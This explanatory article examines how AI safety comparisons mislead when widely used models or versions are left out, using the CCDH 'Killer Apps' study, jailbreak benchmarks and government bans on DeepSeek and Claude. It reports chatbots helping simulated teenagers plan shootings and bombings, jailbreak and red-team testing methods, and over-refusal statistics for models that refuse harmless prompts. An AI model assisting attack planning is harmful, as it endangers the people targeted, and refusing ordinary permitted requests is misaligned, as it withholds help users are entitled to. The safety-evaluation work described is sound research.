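# Gaps in model coverage: how AI safety comparisons mislead when widely used models are left out

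## What a safety comparison can and cannot say about models it did not test

A comparative evaluation puts several AI models or products through the same tests and compares the results. Journalists, campaign groups, universities and government bodies run these studies, and legislators and buyers use the findings. Each study covers a limited set of models, called its model panel. No panel stays complete for long, because companies release new models every few weeks, often under an old product name, and testing takes time and money. Problems arise when people apply the results to models outside the panel.

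### The "Killer Apps" study

On 11 March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online harms and campaigns for regulation, published *Killer Apps*, a study it ran with CNN. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning an attack. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

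Each conversation had two questions that established a troubled state of mind and an interest in past violence, then two that asked for help with a target and a weapon. The researchers ran every combination twice, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Eighteen scenarios, two scored questions and two runs make 72 answers per chatbot, or 720 for all ten. The researchers put each answer into one of three categories, which Voronoi's *Research* lists as assisted, refused and not actionable.

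The study's headline figure, "8 in 10", means only that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their answers. Perplexity assisted every time, Meta AI 97% of the time, and ChatGPT 61% of the time. My AI refused 54% of the time. Claude did best, refusing 49 out of 72 times (68%) and assisting 31% of the time. The average assistance rate across the ten chatbots was about 75%.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. The criticism of the methods concerns the 720 answers. The update is a separate issue, because CCDH and CNN had not tested the updated model.

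### The absence of Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, is not among the ten. The study's key findings, which a blogger copied out in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, list the ten chatbots but give no reason for the choice or for Grok's absence.

Descriptions of the panel differ, so they do not settle the matter. In slides for CCDH, Kaun (2026) called it "the ten biggest AI chatbots". CNN's article described it as "10 of the most popular and widely available", according to the extract that the forum user highplainsdem (2026) posted as *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*. Hart's *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study* refers to popular chatbots that teenagers commonly use. "The ten biggest" is a strong claim that anyone could check if CCDH named its measure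 of size. "10 of the most popular" fits almost any selection of well-known products. Neither phrase is precise enough to serve as an inclusion rule, the stated criterion for choosing which models to test.

Lack of access seems an unlikely explanation for Grok's omission. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* compared the free public versions of eight chatbots, including Grok, during 2025. The US Government Accountability Office also included Grok in its May 2026 tests, described in Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Lack of interest seems just as unlikely. In January 2026 CCDH itself analysed the images that Grok was posting on X, and The New York Times (2026) reported CCDH's estimate that just over three million of them contained sexualized imagery. The reason may be something as ordinary as low use among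 teenagers, but the key findings do not give it.

Readers can also use other evaluations to guess how an untested model would have done. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok unsafe for teenagers in January, citing weak guardrails and frequent violent and sexual material. Grok is therefore more likely to do poorly than well in the CCDH scenarios, but its score can't be worked out from this rating because Common Sense Media ran different tests.

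### What two more chatbots could have done

Suppose CCDH and CNN had also tested Grok and one other chatbot. The headline figure would have been 8 in 12 (67%) if both had mostly refused, and 10 in 12 (83%) if both had mostly assisted. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values the figure could take with those two models included. The same method gives bounds on the average rate of assistance, if we assume the extra chatbots never assisted for the lower bound and always assisted for the upper.

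| Chatbots added to the ten | Share that usually assisted | Average rate of assistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| One | 73% to 82% | 68% to 77% |
| Two | 67% to 83% | 63% to 79% |
| Six | 50% to 88% | 47% to 84% |

How much this matters depends on how people read "8 in 10". If they take it to mean "most of the well-known chatbots", it is hard to overturn, because six more chatbots would have to be added, and all six would have to pass, before the share fell to half. It is weak as a measured rate to compare with next year's or another group's, since adding two chatbots could lower it by 13 points or raise it by three. These bounds also give Replika the same weight as ChatGPT, and they can be much wider when each product is weighted by its use.

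### Three kinds of claim

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a study like this, and an omission does not damage them equally.

A safety comparison can show that a failure exists even if it leaves out widely used models. DeepSeek's chatbot gave detailed advice on hunting rifles to a user who had talked of making a politician pay, and one recorded answer is enough to establish that. Testing Grok or any other missing chatbot would not change this finding. Only a fault in the record or the scoring could overturn it, so OpenAI's complaint about method is relevant here.

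Existence claims can be favourable too. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reported that CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that the technology to prevent this harm exists, and pointed to Claude. His argument requires only one good performer, so it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Its weakness is that Claude still assisted in nearly a third of its answers. The study found a chatbot that does much better than the others but still falls some way short of preventing the harm.

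Leaving a model out of a study doesn't affect comparisons between the models that were tested. Claude assisted in 31% of answers and Perplexity in 100%, on the same questions in the same weeks, and testing Grok would not have changed that difference. But the study doesn't compare Claude with Grok, and comparative claims often become superlatives. "Safest", "least safe" and "only" compare a model with every rival, including the untested ones. CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it actively encouraged violence in seven cases and no other chatbot in the panel did. If an untested chatbot had the same fault, "uniquely" would be false, even though the findings about Character.AI's own behavior would still hold.

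A score is a model's own result, such as Claude's 31%, while a rank is its place among the models tested. With two more chatbots in the panel, Claude could have dropped from first of ten to third of twelve while giving the same 72 answers. Ranks also don't show how far apart models are. Perplexity and Meta AI, at the bottom of the table, are only two answers apart. In this study, each score comes only from the chatbot's own answers, so adding a chatbot cannot change the order of two already in the panel. Some other methods compute scores from contests between models. With those methods, adding or removing a model can change the order of two others, which is called rank reversal.

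The "8 in 10" figure is rough because it reduces every score to a pass or a fail. ChatGPT, which assisted in 44 of 72 answers, counts the same as Perplexity, which assisted in all 72. If ChatGPT had assisted in eight fewer answers, it would have been at exactly half, and the headline would have been "7 in 10".

The third kind of claim, about chatbots in general, depends most on which models were tested. A pollster can generalise from a thousand people selected at random because the people left out should resemble them. CCDH and CNN chose ten well-known products. That is sensible for studying what teenagers are likely to encounter, but the results don't show how safe other chatbots are, and those might be better or a good deal worse.

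The finding still gets restated as a general claim about AI chatbots. The key findings name the ten chatbots first, but CCDH's short summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, gives only "8 in 10 AI chatbots". *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that by October 2026 CCDH was telling the New York City Council that its wider tests of AI chatbots had found 8 in 10 helping to plan violence. That account omits the chatbots' names, the threshold of one half and the test dates, and the tests were by then about ten months old.

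Some evaluators publish only overall figures. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots for repeating false claims but does not release individual scores. It explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that the problem is industry-wide and that individual scores would draw undue attention to the worst performer. Avoiding that is a defensible aim for a campaign, but without individual scores, outsiders cannot work out how testing a different set of models would have changed the average.

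Leaving models out of a safety comparison can greatly change its overall result. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested seven chatbots from four companies against categories of harm in a Canadian bill and obtained harmful content in 145 of 420 attempts, or 35%. The paper warns that this pooled figure combines very different systems, with rates from under 2% to about two-thirds. If the attempts were spread evenly among the seven, leaving out Google's two would have lowered the pooled rate to about 23%. Readers can calculate this because the paper reports the rates separately.

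### Three kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a model, version or test result that is needed to answer the question but missing from the study. A study of teenagers' safety has a gap if it omits a chatbot that many teenagers use, but not if it omits a specialist tool for chemists.

A missing version is harder to notice than a missing model, such as Grok, because the product's name still appears in the table. Google said that the model CCDH tested in December no longer powers Gemini. So the "Gemini" row describes a model that users could not have reached through the app in March.

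Newer models have a mixed safety record, although companies encourage the assumption that they are safer than the ones they replace. Kaun reports that in earlier CCDH tests on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4. Steel and colleagues found no improvement in a newer release of Gemini. A good result may also not hold in later tests. Hart reported that the CCDH researchers wondered how Claude would fare in a repeat, since Anthropic had rolled back a safety pledge after the tests.

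Two results under the same product name can differ widely. Meta AI was close to the worst in *Killer Apps*, at 97%, but in the Canadian audit of June 2026 it was the most resistant consumer product, producing harmful content in 5% of attempts. Between the two tests, Meta told CNN that it had fixed the problem, and it may have. But the two teams asked different questions in different ways, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from any fix without repeating the original scenarios.

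Researchers can at least run a small check, which takes little effort, to see whether versions matter for their own question. *Model comparison appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) did this for a study of chatbots and Kremlin disinformation. It compared two versions of ChatGPT on 13 prompts and two versions of Grok on seven, with four runs of each.

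A safety comparison can include a model but lack some of its test results. Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the consumer app and the API, the programming interface that lets other software use a model. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so it has no API results. They also left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons, so the study has no results on it for any product. *Killer Apps* has a less obvious gap. Character.AI lets users talk to a great many invented personalities, but according to Gizmodo, the researchers tested it in the role of one anime character, so the study does not show how the others would have answered.

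### What a name in the table refers to

Whether a study has a gap also depends on whether its rows stand for models or products. A model is the trained system itself, while a product is what a company builds around a model, including filters on what goes in and out, hidden instructions, age checks, and the choice of which model answers. Gizmodo called Snapchat's My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", yet My AI refused in most of its answers while ChatGPT assisted in most. These are two results in a count of products, but may be closer to one in a count of independent models.

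The Canadian audit ran into the same difficulty within a single brand. ChatGPT produced harmful content in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% through the app. Steel and colleagues could not separate the effect of the app's extra protections from that of the different models, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. People can also use the same product in several places. For its Grok assessment, Common Sense Media tested the phone app, the website and the account that answers people on X.

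Apps and APIs are both hosted services, meaning the model runs on computers that the company controls or rents, with the company's filters and settings. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it elsewhere. OpenAI offers both kinds. In October 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reported on tests by NBC News in which two downloadable OpenAI models gave explicit responses to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. The hosted GPT-5 refused in all 20 of its tests. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that ChatGPT sometimes switches to when users reach their limits, failed in 49% of attempts. A table with one row for "OpenAI" could accurately show any of these results, depending on which model it covered.

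The distinction also affects how long a result stays relevant. A company can change a hosted service at any time, as Google and OpenAI did after the CCDH tests, but it cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. All ten services tested in *Killer Apps* were hosted, so its DeepSeek result applies only to DeepSeek's own chatbot. The company's downloadable model, run on a private server without that chatbot's filters and settings, would need a separate test.

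## Why researchers leave models out

CCDH's key findings don't explain why it chose those ten chatbots, but many research papers do explain their choice of models. These explanations matter because they are often the only clue to how the missing models would have scored.

Suppose a study omits a share m of the models relevant to its question. The tested models average T, and the omitted ones would have averaged U. The full average is then (1 − m)T + mU, so the published average is off by m(T − U). Omitting a tenth of the models can therefore distort the average more than omitting half, if the tenth is far worse than the rest and the half is similar. Readers can calculate m from a list of models, but nobody can observe U, so they have to estimate it from the reasons the models are missing. Government restrictions keep some models out of testing, but most omissions have more ordinary causes.

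### Reliance on earlier studies

In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test of bias, toxicity and truthfulness that runs on a standard laptop. They tried it on three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and one hosted model, Claude Haiku. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-5, saying that an older study, DecodingTrust, already covers the GPT family comprehensively.

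That can't be right for GPT-5, because DecodingTrust dates from 2023, two years before OpenAI released GPT-5. Srikantha and colleagues themselves describe it as a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Its GPT-4 results also come from different tests, so readers can't compare them with the new scores.

One GPT model is also a poor guide to the next. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and scored them out of 100, with higher scores better. For resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards, GPT-5 scored 90.2 and its predecessor GPT-4o scored 51.4. On privacy, GPT-5 scored 69.4 and GPT-4o scored 91.1. A reader who judged GPT-5 by the older model would have underestimated its resistance to jailbreaks and overestimated its performance on privacy.

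This omission has no obvious link with safety and no fixed direction. But it weakens the paper's conclusion that open and closed models differ clearly, because Claude Haiku is the only closed model in the panel. On toxicity, all four models refused every prompt, and the small differences in score (0.050 to 0.085) came from how they worded their refusals. On truthfulness, Haiku got zero because it wrote out explanations where the scoring script required a single letter. Haiku was also the judge for the toxicity and bias tests. Including two GPT models would have helped show whether any of these results applied to closed models in general or only to Haiku.

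### Cost and tooling

Srikantha and colleagues spent less than $2 on API fees. They picked Haiku partly because it was the fastest and cheapest Claude model, and they decided against using GPT-4o as a judge partly because of its price.

In larger studies, adding one model can cost hundreds of dollars. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 AI coding agents cope with the security restrictions that companies impose on software. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times under each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs. Their cost figures imply that adding another agent would cost about $130 if it were as cheap as GPT-5.6 Luna and about $750 if it were as expensive as Grok 4.5. They cite the cost of running all the agents as one obstacle to adding a second set of tasks, so including more models can leave less money for testing them on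 a wider range of tasks.

Researchers on tight budgets tend to test each company's smaller models, which often do worse on safety. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. In the African languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful answer 32.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. Haiku is also older, so size may not explain the whole difference, but NBC News found a similar gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Testing only cheap models therefore probably makes the big companies' flagship models look less safe than they are. The results may still be a fair picture of what people get on free plans, where smaller models handle many of the requests.

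Researchers can leave out a model they could easily afford to test because it doesn't work well with their tools. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for harmful tendencies. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's testing tools were best suited to. The tests covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4), but not GPT-5.

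The interface that serves a model has nothing to do with how safe it is, but readers can still guess how leaving out o3-pro biased the comparison. OpenAI built o3-pro as a version of o3 that spends longer on each answer. In the tests, o3 came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while the other three OpenAI models often looked more worrying than either Claude model. If o3-pro behaved like o3, its absence made OpenAI's range look slightly worse than it was. This inference is weak because longer reasoning could have made the behavior better or worse.

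### Testing only what researchers can host

Some teams avoid hosted services. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, which the researchers ran themselves on Nvidia chips, and collected more than 7.1 million responses. They acknowledge that this excludes widely used systems such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, whose safety training may be quite different. Those three date from 2024, so adding them would not have brought the audit up to date.

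Researchers who leave out hosted models argue that downloaded weights allow a controlled test that others can reproduce, while a hosted service does not. This is a strong argument, because once a company changes the service, a later team can't go back to the earlier version.

In this case the omission is related to safety, because downloaded models lack a hosted service's filters. In the NBC News tests, OpenAI's downloadable models did far worse than the hosted GPT-5. An audit of open-weight models alone will probably make AI look more dangerous than the services most people use. There are exceptions, such as the open-weight Gemma4-31B, which tied with Claude-4.5 at 80.0 in the overall scores of Deniz and colleagues.

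Self-hosting also favors small models, since the largest need more hardware than most university teams have. The two DeepSeek entries in the audit are distilled models, meaning existing smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers 29.7% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 15.7%.

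Al Hasan and Biswas argue that safety behavior is fairly stable within a family, so one model can reasonably represent its relatives. If so, gaps within a family would hardly matter. But their evidence comes from a few generations of Llama and Qwen, too few for statistical significance, and their own DeepSeek pair fits the claim poorly. The results of Deniz and colleagues fit it even less well. When developers distilled R1 into an existing base model, the base model's score for withstanding deliberately confusing wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while R1 itself scored 67.2. Readers may therefore learn very little about DeepSeek's main model from a row labelled "DeepSeek" in a self-hosted study.

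### Models withdrawn during a study

xAI retired Grok-3 and Grok-4 while Akinode and colleagues were still testing them. The team kept the results it already had, so neither model vanished from the paper, but Grok-3 had no results for isiXhosa, one of the seven African languages. To keep the comparison even, the researchers dropped isiXhosa from every model's main African-language average.

Leaving isiXhosa out of the averages was a reasonable way to keep Grok-3 in the comparison, but it reversed the order of two other models. In the published averages, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 63.4% of harmful requests in African languages and GPT-4o refused 60.7%. Sonnet 5 did unusually badly in isiXhosa, where it refused only about 39%. Adding isiXhosa back, using the paper's own detailed results, lowers Sonnet 5 to about 60% and raises GPT-4o to about 61%, which puts GPT-4o ahead.

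Most of the answers Sonnet 5 gave to isiXhosa requests it didn't refuse missed the point and contained nothing harmful, so it isn't necessarily the more dangerous of the two. But a reader comparing refusal rates would have no reason to suspect that a retired Grok model had affected the ranking.

Companies usually retire models because they are old, which makes a company's record look safer if its older models are less safe. Grok-3 gave harmful answers to 31.5% of the African-language requests and its successor Grok-4.3 to 11.6%, so xAI's record would have looked better if Grok-3 had been unavailable for testing. Older models are not always less safe, however. Grok-4 gave harmful answers to only 9.0% of the requests, and GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor in CCDH's earlier tests on self-harm and related subjects. The absence of a discontinued model doesn't matter to someone choosing a model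 today, but it removes evidence needed by anyone studying what users encountered last year.

### Undisclosed results and informative missingness

The omissions described so far mostly follow from researchers' circumstances. The problem is more serious when a result is missing for reasons related to what it would have been. Statisticians call this informative missingness. For example, a survey of drinking habits has this problem if heavy drinkers tend not to reply.

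*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) compares ten models using scores collected from public documents, with no new testing, and excludes any model with "materially incomplete disclosure". It states this rule in a parenthesis, without a threshold or a list of the models removed. The rule is understandable, since unpublished scores can't be collected, but it gives a company that expects poor results a reason to publish little. Companies that publish poor results are then judged on them, while the least open developers are left out of the comparison.

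The ten remaining models give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Ulurmak and Kurban's core safety score runs from 0 to 1 and averages resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and protection of privacy. Transparency has a separate score.

| Models | Number | Average core safety |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transparency score (0.67) | 4 | 0.71 |
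| Lower transparency score (0.33) | 6 | 0.55 |
| All | 10 | 0.61 |

If a stricter rule had removed the six less transparent models, the average would have risen from 0.61 to 0.71 without any model becoming safer. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying m (0.6) by the gap between the groups (0.16) gives an error of about 0.10.

This is only an illustration. Ulurmak and Kurban picked the models by hand and warn against ranking them, because the scores come from tests that differ in method. They also flag eight of the 40 safety scores as estimates, all for Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, which are among the less transparent models. An assumption that secretive companies do badly could have influenced those estimates. Without these three models, the less transparent group averages 0.57, so most of the gap remains.

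Grok 4 also shows how filling a gap with estimates can mislead readers. A separate table of sources shows that six of its seven indicators are estimates and the seventh is partly estimated. Its row looks as complete as those of Claude or GPT, so a reader who skips the notes would take the figures for measurements, whereas an empty row would at least have made the gap obvious.

Ulurmak and Kurban point out that academics have more to gain from publishing a successful attack than a failed one, while companies can emphasize the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran. Because of this selective reporting, academic papers as a group may overstate how often safeguards fail, and company reports may understate it.

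A public leaderboard's rules can create the same weakness. Deniz and colleagues publish detailed results for the models they test, but they let providers submit a model privately or make any result private later. Providers have little reason to hide good scores. If even a few hide bad ones, the public average will be too favorable, and visitors to the site won't know by how much.

A model's own scores can also leave out part of its behavior. When safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic by default has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5. They kept this arrangement because a company that deploys the model would get it too, and they say that the scores describe the two models combined. That is the right choice for buyers, but it leaves out how Fable 5 itself would answer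 the flagged requests. Those answers matter most for safety because the filters select requests that look risky.

### Terms of service and account bans

To test a hosted service, researchers need an account and have to accept the company's terms. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and many safety tests consist of such attempts. Companies evidently don't always enforce the ban, since Deniz and colleagues ran jailbreak tests on commercial models through the official interfaces, under the standard terms, within the rate limits and with the companies' filters on. But a team that relies on a company's tolerance can lose access halfway through a study.

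A ban of this kind would bias the remaining results. The testers who draw out the worst material are the most likely to set off a company's monitoring, so the missing results would tend to be the bad ones. If a study moves from mild requests to severe ones, a suspension partway through would leave only results for the milder requests. A term requiring the company's consent before publication would have a similar effect. In each case the hosted service looks safer than it is. Open-weight models have no such protection, since testers can run their own copies.

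Companies' safety systems can also interrupt ordinary tests. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, which used a standard set of coding problems, classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI affected 98 runs and five of the 12 agents. The researchers kept those runs in the totals, and the resulting failures lowered no agent's score by more than 2.2 percentage points. Discarding the runs would have hidden a problem that paying customers also face.

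One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a company's advance promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) still discuss safe harbors as proposals. They expect safe harbors to make failures easier to discover and reproduce, but caution against treating a company's participation as evidence that its models are safe.

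Under a voluntary safe harbor, some models would probably still be missing for reasons related to their safety, since companies with problems to hide have less reason to sign up. Companies also cannot waive criminal law, so a promise from OpenAI or Google would not have allowed the Canadian audit to include child sexual abuse material, which it left out for legal reasons.

Unequal access also complicates comparisons between open and closed models. Researchers can examine and attack the weights of an open model directly, which they can't do through an API. Ulurmak and Kurban note that a longer list of known failures may therefore mean only that a model was easier to test.

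### When a limited panel is enough

Readers often can't find out which of these reasons applies. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports and found that only seven specified the resources the evaluators had, such as their level of access to the model, computing power and time. Three gave details such as how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None specified what would make its results out of date.

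*Audit Cards* does not tally which models evaluators test. The seven panels discussed in this section illustrate how much coverage varies, but not what is typical of the field. The table covers five large American developers and counts both hosted and open-weight models.

| Study | Models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikantha and colleagues | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
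| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint test, as reported by VentureBeat | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davidovich and colleagues | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Akinode and colleagues (main results) | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deniz and colleagues | 121 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

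The number of models is a poor guide to coverage. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, while Ulurmak and Kurban covered all five developers with ten. Including a developer also doesn't mean including its widely used models. The only Google model tested by Srikantha and colleagues, and by Al Hasan and Biswas, is a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which is very different from the Gemini models that people use in Google's apps.

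Researchers have good reasons for some omissions. One is that a limited panel can suit a limited question. Davidovich and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much performance each agent loses under security restrictions, so they compared each agent with its own unrestricted performance. Adding Gemini would not have changed the loss they measured for Grok 4.5. Ulurmak and Kurban kept their panel small so that they could check every figure against its source by hand, and a larger panel might have contained more errors.

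Al Hasan and Biswas asked whether models that refuse more harmless requests also give fewer harmful answers. Among the models they tested, the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Airavata alone shows that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety, and results from GPT or Claude couldn't change that.

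The same paper goes too far when it concludes that models fail to block attacks on disabled people "across all ecosystems". This claim covers every major family of models, but the panel includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

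## How national-security restrictions decide what can be tested

Governments also keep models out of safety comparisons, usually through rules they wrote for another purpose. A state bans a Chinese app to protect its data, for example, and researchers at the state's universities can no longer test it. The main restrictions differ in whom they bar, what they cover and how long they last.

| Restriction | Whom it bars | What it covers | How long it lasts |
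|---|---|---|---|
| University bans on Chinese AI | Staff and students at some public universities | DeepSeek, on university devices and networks | No stated end |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | The US military and its contractors | Claude, in defense work | Since March 2026 |
| Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals, and in practice all users | Anthropic's two newest models at the time | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
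| Classified testing | Anyone without clearance | Test questions and results | Until the government releases them |

### Bans on DeepSeek at public universities

In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia became the first US states to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to National Law Review's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use on State Devices and Networks* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a chatbot app and publishes open-weight models. The governors were mainly worried about data. Texas wanted to keep "data-harvesting AI" away from its critical infrastructure. New York cited links to foreign surveillance and censorship, and the risk that DeepSeek could harvest user data and steal technology secrets. Virginia's order bars state employees from downloading or using the DeepSeek app on government devices.

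Public universities then applied the bans on campus. The University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York, tells faculty, staff and students not to download or access DeepSeek on university-owned devices or university networks, according to *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026). The University of Texas at Austin has blocked DeepSeek and other listed technologies since 27 February 2025, according to UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications*. Neither university gives an end date for its restrictions.

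Neither rule mentions downloaded weights. The Texas list names "DeepSeek (app)", which suggests that a researcher may run a downloaded copy of the model on a university server. It also names Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei as whole companies, and all three develop AI models. A strict reader could conclude that UT Austin allows DeepSeek's weights but not Tencent's, although the university probably didn't intend that. Buffalo's wording is less clear because "DeepSeek AI" could mean the chatbot or anything the company makes, and fetching the weights over the campus network is a download.

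Neither university states an exemption for research. UT Austin expressly bars people who do university business, including research, from using the listed technologies on personal devices that they also use for that business. Keeping a separate phone for DeepSeek's app doesn't avoid the ban, because testing the app for a university study is itself university business. Buffalo's narrower rule covers only university devices and networks, so a researcher there could apparently test the app on a personal phone with a mobile data plan. Buffalo also gives researchers an email address for questions about DeepSeek, so it may make exceptions.

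Both rules restrict downloading, access and use. They don't seem to cover analyzing answers that a colleague elsewhere has collected, so a Texas team could still join a comparative evaluation that includes DeepSeek's app if a partner university ran the DeepSeek tests.

A second Texas list, *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* from the state's higher education board (THECB), names Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, among others. Several of these companies publish open-weight models. The law behind the list only stops universities from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software, so the ban is much narrower than it looks. A researcher who downloads Alibaba's Qwen for a safety test isn't signing such a contract, although a cautious compliance office might not make that distinction.

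### Running the weights instead of the app

Researchers who can't use DeepSeek's app can often download its weights and run them on their own servers. Al Hasan and Biswas tested two DeepSeek models this way, though they did not cite a ban. Self-hosting addresses the governors' main worry, because nothing the researcher types reaches DeepSeek.

But a self-hosted model differs from the product people use because it lacks the company's filters and hidden instructions. The company may also have moved the app to a newer model whose weights it hasn't published, and a lab with limited hardware may have to run a smaller or compressed version.

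Filters would normally make an app safer than the bare weights, as the NBC News tests suggested for OpenAI's hosted and downloadable models. It is hard to guess how large the difference is for DeepSeek. The rifle advice in the CCDH study shows only that the DeepSeek app's protections were far from complete.

Censorship, which New York also cited, is a good example of what researchers lose when they can't test the app. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model will avoid certain political subjects if the company trained it to, but will discuss them freely if the company blocks them only with a filter in the app. Researchers who can test both the app and the weights will see which it is, while those who can test only the weights might wrongly conclude that the company doesn't censor its product.

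The bans also make it harder to check the concern behind them. To find out what data the app collects and where it goes, a researcher has to install the app and watch its network traffic, because the model's weights don't contain that information. The bans leave fewer independent researchers who could tell the public how serious the danger is, though a state can run its own checks and doesn't need academic proof before it protects its own data.

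Researchers can host a model themselves only if its developer publishes the weights. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so researchers who lose access to Claude can't run their own copy.

### The Pentagon's restrictions on Claude

The restrictions on Anthropic resulted from a contract dispute. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its conditions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

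On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

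Federal agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewalls, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. Several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI was testing Anthropic's safeguards by June, so any interruption to its work was temporary.

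The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The NNSA also tested Claude's safety. Federal officials and Anthropic had been checking since at least 2024 whether Claude would give away sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The instruction was broad enough to cover that testing, and Salem (2026) asked in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* what would happen to the partnership.

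Federally funded laboratories couldn't tell what the ban covered. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Hegseth's announcement seemed to bar military contractors from buying anything from Anthropic, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it restricted only work that involved military contracts.

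*Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, while waiting for an answer, some research organizations froze new uses of Claude or separated their accounts and data by contract. They also sped up evaluations of alternative models. The announcement was therefore changing which models these teams evaluated before Anthropic had received any formal notice.

The formal documents didn't agree on the scope of the ban either, so a laboratory's lawyer could have given three different answers within a week about what it covered. A letter that Anthropic received on 4 March excluded it from contracts involving national-security systems, which was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and extended the ban to all contracts with defense companies.

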